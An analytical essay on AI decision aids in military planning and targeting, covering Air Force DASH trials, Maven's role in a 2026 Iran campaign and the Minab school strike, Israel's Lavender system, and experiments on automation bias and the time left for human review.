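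Exercise Victor shows that estimates can have a larger effect. With Brooke's loss rates, between 81 and 86 percent of the German force would have got ashore. If the Germans had instead lost 30 percent in the crossing and 30 percent of the remainder on landing, only 49 percent would have. The first figure might lead a prime minister to keep the tanks in Britain, and the second to send them. Cohen doesn't accuse Brooke of slanting the numbers. Churchill accepted that an exercise could reasonably start from such assumptions, and objected only to basing serious military thought on them.

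Advisers also have influence outside the meeting. *Bargaining with Military* (Payne, 2023) examines the 2007 "surge" of American troops in Iraq and the later debate about withdrawing them. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both deferred to military officials at times on the war's broad direction, because voters might punish a president who seemed to go against the military's wishes. A targeting program has no such public following, but one can infer that a general who can tell Congress that the president rejected the computer's best plan might gain one.

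### Software that drafts the options

In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on experience in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to explain how staffs turn a leader's request into a course of action, the military term for a proposed way of carrying out a mission. The request may be verbal and only partly formed. Someone on the staff is assigned to it, frames the problem, breaks it into parts, and produces a paper, a course of action or a decision brief. Canter wants agencies to automate much of this work, but warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking and the chain of human accountability.

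The staff officer who enters the objective into a planning program frames the problem by deciding what counts as success, before the leader sees anything. Suppose a president wants to stop missile attacks on shipping without drawing neighboring countries into the war. The program needs a measurable objective, and it is easier to count destroyed launchers than to measure success in keeping the war from spreading.

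A civilian can also choose the wrong measure. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system for drafting courses of action, and offers the Vietnam body count as a warning. Under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the number of enemy dead became a leading sign of progress. Units exaggerated it to please their superiors, and it was a poor guide to the enemy's determination. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders had considered the body count effective. A program set to maximize such a number would act on that goal faster than McNamara's staff could, so the person who sets the objective needs to hear from people who see its results.

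The program or its operators then discard most of the options before a commander sees them. In a 2025 Air Force trial, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to the Department of War. Reading one tool's output at a minute per solution would take 100 hours. If the screen shows the best three solutions for each problem, the commander chooses among 1 percent of them. A plan that destroys fewer launchers but stays away from the port may never appear, because the program scored it lower.

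### Questions with checkable answers

Churchill asked for numbers that someone else could check. A language model asked to justify a recommended plan, however, will usually produce a fluent explanation that may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. The questions below are inferred from Cohen's method and apply it to software. A person can test the answer to each one without trusting the model.

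| Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which facts does the plan depend on, and how old are they? | Analysts compare them with the original records |
| How much fuel, ammunition and transport does it need? | Logistics staff compare the totals with what the force has |
| Which options did the program discard, and under what rule? | Planners restore a few and examine them |
| What change would put a different option first? | Operators make that change and run the program again |
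| If the plan is working, what should we see by tomorrow? | Analysts compare the prediction with events |

The question about changes works well for the launcher and the radar in the earlier scoring example. The radar scored 5.4. The launcher scored (0.9 × 10) − (weight × 3), so it ranks first only if the weight on civilian deaths is below 1.2. At a weight of 1, it ranks first only if the probability that it is a launcher is above 84 percent. A defense secretary who learned both thresholds would know that a small change in the weight or the probability could reverse the ranking.

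Planners could also adapt Churchill's request for a matching British landing in France by having the program plan the same operation for the enemy, with the same loss rates and supply rules. If the enemy's plan looked absurdly easy, they would need to re-examine the assumptions.

Some good advice might fail all these tests. In War on the Rocks, Brooks cites the AlphaGo move that baffled Lee Sedol, which was part of a winning game. Churchill's method would have counted the lack of an explanation against the adviser. That is usually sensible with human planners, who can normally defend a plan they have thought through. With a program, the lack of an explanation is weaker evidence of error, and the program's past record matters more.

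However, a record from Go is unusually reliable because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result. Gallitelli cites Leo Tolstoy's contrast between chess and war, where chance, confusion and the will of the fighters upset the calculation. A president can't fight the same war again to find out whether a baffling recommendation was good. One reasonable response is to try such advice first where a mistake can be reversed, such as when moving a surveillance drone, and to demand more explanation before a strike.

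### What staffs found in trials

In 2025, the Air Force held the second of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, giving software developers two weeks to build tools that matched aircraft and weapons with targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans would have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. Errors like this are harder to catch than obvious ones because the rest of the plan looks right.

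The Department of War described the same experiment more favorably, reporting that the tools were about as accurate as people. It also said that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults.

The most striking result came from DASH-3, in the fall of 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. The Air Force reports in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

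Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The 97 percent figure is for one tool, whose developers had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which people forgot under pressure but the best software did not. Organizers had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully model them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

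The developers' preparation matters to Cohen's argument because whoever translated the commander's guidance into data had to interpret it, and the program then worked from that interpretation. A civilian who questioned only the finished plan would miss a misunderstanding introduced during the translation.

The trials continued in 2026, with a May exercise that combined tools from different suppliers. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results again showed much faster decisions, although analysis was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that a later sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention.

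These experiments show how good a tool's plans can be, but not whether a staff will notice a bad one. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team they watched in a Pacific wargame at the U.S. Army War College on July 18, 2025. The team used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The organizers discouraged its use at first, and once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a solution. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players took 30 minutes to realize this, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

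In an exercise on July 1, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than an AI model's first recommendation, so people do not always adopt a machine's first suggestion. But the students did not bring up Taiwan, which was not in the scenario or the model's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because earlier classes had discussed Taiwan when it was more often in the news.

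Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to considerations outside its data. One omission by a 2024 model is too little evidence for that, especially since the students missed the same point. They call their own evidence anecdotal and give no participant numbers. The July 18 episode is more persuasive as an illustration of how a staff can get attached to a plan it did not write. Experiments on why people defer to machines provide stronger evidence about how often this happens.

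### Rival advisers and what they cost in time

None of these exercises was designed to test a rival adviser, so the estimates below are inferences. The fastest kind of rival adviser is a second AI model, which can review a plan in seconds or minutes, but people then have to investigate its objections. If ten of 100 plans were flawed, a second model that caught half the flawed plans and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the sound ones would flag five flawed plans and nine sound ones. If a planner spent ten minutes on each flagged plan, the check would take 140 minutes and still miss five flawed plans.

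Even models from different developers can leave out the same thing if they receive the same briefing, as the students and Donovan both did with Taiwan. The second model would be more likely to detect a mistaken objective if it received the president's original guidance instead of the staff's translation of it.

A person assigned to argue the other side can bring in facts that are missing from the briefing. Someone whose only job was to find reasons the War College plan would fail might have checked its resources in the first few minutes. But this person needs time to read the plan and its data, and a commander who will not punish them for what they find. If they also have to write an alternative, it could take about 19 minutes for a comparable problem, based on the human teams' times in DASH-3, while the machine's plan is ready in under a minute. Canter warns that interdependent teams lose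 coordination when they work at very different speeds. An impatient commander could respond by ignoring the slower team.

Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult the AI, when no machine plan can influence them yet. They also advise that a person brief the plan and take responsibility for its consequences. This gives planners a further reason to understand the plan, since they will have to answer the commander's questions.

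Civilian staff with technical expertise take the longest to provide. Defense secretaries need people who can read a program's settings and people who understand what the president wants. In *Mightier Than the Sword*, Friend argues that civilians' own expertise lies in fitting military policy into national politics. She reports that Congress reduced this capacity with a 2017 law that cut the number of senior civilian executives in the secretary's office by 25 percent and enlarged the role of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

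Rebuilding that staff could take years of hiring and training. Its members would add little delay during a crisis if they had already examined the program's objective and its rules for discarding options. Churchill spent about six weeks corresponding over one exercise, and a president who must approve a strike within the hour has no time for a similar inquiry.

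## How speed and volume cut the time for human review

A president who has no time to question a plan can leave the questions to officers and analysts, but they also run short of time when software recommends targets faster than people can check them. Review time is the time a person has to examine one machine recommendation before approving or rejecting it. It depends on how many recommendations arrive and how many people are available to check them.

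### The arithmetic of review time

If n reviewers are on duty for S seconds and receive N recommendations, the average review time is

review time = nS / N

A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives these figures:

| Recommendations in 24 hours | 1 reviewer | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

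The Pentagon has not published the number of people who review targets, so these figures are upper limits calculated for assumed staff sizes. They assume that reviewers do nothing else and that only one reviewer checks each target. If two reviewers have to check each target, the time for each check halves. Recommendations may also arrive in bursts. Ten reviewers who receive 200 in an hour have three minutes for each, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

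The formula also gives the number of reviewers needed for a given standard of review. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 recommendations a day require 21 reviewers on duty at all times, and 5,000 require 105. With 12-hour shifts, filling those positions takes twice as many people.

The figure of 5,000 targets a day is an estimate of Maven's capacity, not a recorded daily total. GZERO Media (2026) attributes it to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven. She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterward. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, gave a similar figure for the earlier capacity. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him saying the command had built a system to handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, "with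 the capacity to do even more."

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. While American officers planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Maven also helped evaluate strikes afterward. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

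Accounts differ on whether the figure of 1,000 for the first day of the US campaign in Iran refers to targets generated with AI or targets struck. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. But General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that American forces had struck more than 1,000 (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry cite a Washington Post story, and The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a partial reprint of the Post's reporting, also reports that 1,000 targets were struck. According to a Post passage quoted by Reece (2026), Maven suggested "hundreds of targets" during the planning.

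The 1,000 figure most likely counts targets struck. The number that software proposed that day is not public and could be higher or lower. If officers rejected a third of the recommendations, they would have reviewed 1,500 to approve 1,000. But if many targets came from older lists, the software might have proposed only a few hundred.

The first day was also unusually busy. Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*) and about 6,000 after 13 days (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days (Breaking Defense, *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*). That averages 342 a day, which would give ten reviewers about 42 minutes for each target.

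Officers could also have reviewed the first day's targets in advance. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. A team that kept ten reviewers on duty around the clock for 30 days could have spent more than seven reviewer-hours on each of 1,000 targets. Manson also says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the strikes of the first 24 hours don't have to be the result of AI.

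A long planning period helps only if someone uses it to recheck the targets. People familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale. Planners had also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. A commander in 2026 could receive a full file on a target that analysts had examined carefully in 2013 but not reviewed recently.

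### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

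The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images examined by the Post show a wall separating it from the base since 2015 and a play area by 2017. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile. Israel denied any role.

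Everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters. By their account, an American analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that did not connect to the main targeting database. Other analysts looked at the site in later years, but nobody updated the database.

The Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed alerts that old intelligence needed fresh checks, three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

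Reports in September added that some of Central Command's staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both reports are right, some staff were relying on Maven to warn them while commanders were setting aside warnings they already had.

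Maven's role remains unclear. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Even if it did, the mistake need not have started with the software, since a former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. RUSI attributes Minab to human error caused by careless intelligence work, and adds that cuts to the offices that work to reduce civilian harm probably made it worse.

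Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the use of AI in the strike had not crossed the company's "red lines," according to Russian state media outlet RT's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision.

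A reviewer with 86 seconds would probably have missed the error, but the building had stood there for years, so analysts had ample time to correct the record. Speed mattered because rechecking old targets would have delayed the attack. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 entries carried a warning and each needed two hours of work. Twenty analysts working 12-hour days would take more than eight days to clear them. A commander could ask for the extra time, drop the unchecked targets or ignore the warnings. The first two choices affect the timing and scope of a war, so civilians should have known about them.

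It is not publicly known whether any civilian leader knew of the warnings. The investigators reported to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The senators had asked for the full report by July 20. When asked that month about releasing it, Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

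The Pentagon also put off the review of all relevant intelligence that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always conducts after a notable strike. Zachary Cohen of CNN reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the review by early July. One official told him that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. Another source said leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The agency's director later lost his job. In Feaver's terms, civilians who punish accurate reports reduce their own ability to monitor the military. Commanders also lose the chance to learn from mistakes during the war.

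### Whether human approval is enough

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses listed in the hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

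Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. The witnesses could accept his account of who approves strikes and still be right to question what that approval achieves. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN's Lyngaas that investigators examining a strike like Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Human approval alone does not show that this reliance was reasonable.

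When volume rises and the number of reviewers does not, undetected errors can grow faster than the number of recommendations. In an invented example, suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and ten reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors when they have 14 minutes for each recommendation but only 30 percent when they have three. At 1,000 recommendations a day, 50 are wrong and the reviewers miss 10. At 5,000 a day, 250 are wrong and they miss 175. Volume has grown fivefold and undetected errors more than seventeenfold, even though a person approved every strike in both cases.

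The concern about shorter review times assumes that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. Experiments on how people treat machine advice would have to measure the size of that effect. The concern also assumes that a longer look would help. At Minab, an analyst might have spent an hour on the database entry and found nothing wrong, but seen the playground within five minutes of looking at recent satellite images.

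### Gaza and the 20-second check

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the same issue earlier. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas the military had produced about 50 a year before the system was introduced. If the system ran every day, it would generate 730 times as many targets a year. If a staff had been able to spend eight hours on each target before, the same number of people would have about 39 seconds for each to review them all.

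The best-known claim about review time comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on the Lavender database, which scores people for possible lethal action. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. Sources said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

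The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Both sides agree that software organized the intelligence and that a person had to act on it. They disagree about how much the person did. The officers were anonymous and described their own experience, which may not have been typical of every unit or period. The military described its rules, which do not show how long analysts spent following them. Records of when each file was opened and approved could help resolve this, but neither side has published any.

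If the officers' account is accurate, more time would not have fixed the check they described. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer could approve 180 people an hour, and with a 10 percent error rate, about 18 of those approvals would be mistakes. Confirming that the target is male catches an error only when the system has flagged a woman or girl. A civilian man with a militant's name or old phone would pass however long the reviewer listened to his voice.

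### The case for speed

Supporters of AI decision aids argue that the software could give people more time to think by collecting data for them. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and only 3 percent analyzing it.

In an Army exercise, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. If Cukor's estimate applied to the larger staff, its analysis would have equaled the full-time work of about 60 people. Twenty people doing nothing but analysis would provide a third as much. The comparison is rough, since Cukor was speaking generally and much of the 2003 staff may never have reviewed targets. It suggests that if commanders cut staff as far as the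 software allows, each target could receive less human judgment even when software does nearly all the clerical work.

Sorting recommendations by difficulty could give reviewers more time for the hard ones. Ten reviewers have 240 working hours in a day between them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 recommendations are simple, such as a launcher in open desert, and take three minutes each. These take 45 hours and leave 195 for the other 100 targets, or almost two hours each. If the reviewers divided their time evenly, they would have about 14 minutes for every target.

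The sorting has to be right, however. A building that the database had listed for years as part of a naval base might well have been sorted as a simple case. To catch the error, the software would have to compare the entry with a source outside the database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts favor an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies sent to a person. Such a check takes very little time, and it might have flagged the school at Minab and so prevented the error that critics of AI cite.

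People can also die when review is slow. If a missile crew will be ready to fire at an air base in 20 minutes, it can fire before a 30-minute review of a strike on it ends. By March 2, with Iranian missiles and drones hitting targets around the region, the Pentagon had reported four American deaths. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, argues more generally that drone swarms will overwhelm people's ability to respond, so armies will counter them with more autonomy, which people will have to trust because they will be unable to supervise everything.

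This argument is strong for a launcher that is about to fire but weak for a building such as a suspected arms depot, which will usually still be there tomorrow. A commander can wait for a new photograph and lose little. A rule that allowed quick approval only for targets that could move or attack soon would keep most of the benefit of speed. It would not have prevented every rushed error. Scharre also recalls that the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with people "in the loop." After the second shootdown, the military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

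Commanders can use the time that software saves for checking targets or for more strikes. Kurilla said that the pace of operations in Afghanistan had depended partly on how quickly staff could gather and analyze data. When that limit disappeared, the command increased the number of strikes. A commander who is losing soldiers to missile attacks has good reason to choose more strikes, but reviewers then have only a few minutes per target again.

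### Approving categories instead of strikes

The shortage of time also affects people higher in the chain of command. The Post reports that American strikes usually need approval from a three-star commander. An officer who approved 1,000 targets individually in a day would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, so the practical course is to approve lists. A president who gave one minute to each of the 13,000 targets in Iran would have spent 217 hours, or 27 eight-hour days out of 38.

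Trump approved the campaign once. His order reached Central Command through Hegseth on the afternoon of February 27, and Caine quoted it: "Operation Epic Fury is approved. No aborts. Good luck." Hegseth said the aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to ensure that it never had nuclear weapons. He said the forces had "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement." Civilians had thus decided what kinds of targets to destroy and left the military to choose which buildings to strike.

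Approving targets by category is an old and legitimate practice. Huntington would have recommended it, and Feaver's theory allows it as long as civilians can monitor the results. A few officials choosing targets in Washington would also lack the knowledge that officers on the spot have.

When civilians approve a category of targets, their control depends on whoever decides what belongs in it. An order to destroy the Iranian navy came to cover a school because a database still listed the school as naval property. If software does more of the sorting, what a civilian order covers will depend more on labels that no civilian has seen.

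Reports that list targets by category hide the same mistake. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the number of targets struck and lists their types, such as command centers, air defenses and missile sites. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the White House also reported by category on April 8. A strike on a wrongly labeled building would add one to such a total and look like a success. As with the body count in Vietnam, a rising total shows activity, so civilian overseers need separate evidence of what the strikes hit.

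Preset limits on civilian deaths can also save civilian officials' time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike that commanders thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all of them went ahead, Michael Gordon of *The New York Times* reported in *U.S. Air Raids in '02 Prepared for War in Iraq* (2003). Abraham's sources described a looser arrangement in Gaza, in which the Israeli military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks of the war. The military said that it weighs each strike individually and does not carry out any that it expects to cause excessive harm to civilians.

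A threshold like Rumsfeld's keeps the most serious cases with a civilian, but it can stop working as the number of targets rises. Suppose that 2 percent of targets exceed the limit and the secretary needs 15 minutes to review each one. At 1,000 targets a day, the reviews take five hours. At 5,000, they take 25 hours, so the secretary has to raise the limit, delegate the decision or approve targets without reading the files. Congress could ask about the first two because they are formal decisions. Approval without reading would be harder to notice, since the rule would still be in place and the secretary would still sign every file.

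The threshold also relies on the estimate of civilian deaths, which depends on the same data as the label. If planners at Minab believed the building was military, they would have expected few civilian deaths, and their estimate would have been below almost any limit a secretary might set.

Civilians could control the pace by setting a minimum review time for fixed targets. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock and a 30-minute minimum, a headquarters could approve no more than 480 fixed targets a day. A general who wanted more would have to ask the secretary for more reviewers or a shorter minimum, and the secretary would have to decide. Congress could check whether the rule was being followed if it knew how many reviewers were on duty, which the Pentagon has not made public.

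## Why people under time pressure accept machine advice

A minimum review time improves targeting only if reviewers use it to look for errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes this less likely. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice in favor of their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. Experiments have found both, and recent studies of military personnel found less automation bias than many people expected from earlier research on civilians.

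### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example when an analyst confirms the label "launcher" on a picture of a water truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If software draws no box around a launcher hidden under netting, the analyst may scroll past it. The case of the school at Minab may have involved an error of omission, if some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

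Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and people tend to save effort when a ready answer is available. An analyst who watches several video feeds has less attention for each one, so the machine's answer becomes more attractive. Time pressure should strengthen this effect, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people depended more on automation when short of time and another in which they depended on it less.

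A good track record can also make people careless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a program is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks 100 recommendations will find one mistake on average and may conclude that the other 99 checks were wasted.

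More accurate software can be safer overall even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In an invented example, reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors made by a program that is right 80 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of those made by a program that is right 99 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations from each program, reviewers miss 40 of the first program's 200 errors and eight of the second's ten. A commander who uses the second program and relies on reviewers to prevent a rare disaster therefore has little protection.

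### Experiments with civilians

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

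People with a moderate background in AI switched their answers after AI advice most often, an estimated 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to see its limits. Because the advice was often right, these figures measure people's openness to advice more than their errors.

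People also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had tight time limits and also hid more of the airplane, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in a simulated drone war. Each participant saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but participants did not know this.

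When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent of the time in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for initial answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41.3 percent in the second. A plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box had almost as much influence as a humanlike robot that talked and gestured.

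This behavior looks less foolish given that participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Suppose someone is right 65 percent of the time and believes that a machine, whose mistakes are independent, is right 80 percent of the time. When the two disagree, that person should conclude that the machine has about a 68 percent chance of being right. Switching made sense given what the participants believed, but their belief was wrong, and they had no way to discover this because nobody told them which answers were correct. Analysts are in the same position when their headquarters never checks what its strikes hit.

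Experiments on civilians cannot show how trained staff would behave with a system they use every day. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no commander waiting for an answer and no career at stake, and they worked with the robot for only 12 rounds. Training and experience might make officers more skeptical, while fatigue and pressure from superiors might make them less so. The experiments do show that people can defer to a useless machine even after they have committed to an answer and have unlimited time to reconsider.

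### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the airplane task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, compared with 9 percent for the civilians. When trials with correct advice were excluded, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

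The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the airplanes in the practice rounds. The civilians managed 52 percent, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. But the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets who volunteered may have been unusually interested.

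Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice. The figure probably overstates the problem, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers. Each trainee controlled a simulated gun and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers with an object such as a rifle, phone or camera. Some clips had labels like those of an AI vision system. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether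 the trainees shot when they should have.

The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored even the correct ones. A sample of 81 is also too small to rule out a modest effect. In a fuller report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can see.

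Holbrook and colleagues' robot also told people that it could be wrong, yet they deferred to it. The results may differ because the Australian trainees could watch the stranger for themselves, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. If so, people rely on a machine most when they lack evidence of their own. An analyst who receives coordinates and a risk score resembles the participants in the drone experiment more than the trainees.

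The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of a targeting decision aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

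This result contradicts the common assumption that soldiers will defer to software in targeting. But the study compared two sources of advice without establishing how much checking either one deserved. If soldiers approved, say, 80 percent of strikes suggested by people and 70 percent of those suggested by software, both rates could be too high. Participants also knew they were in a study and that nobody would die. Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

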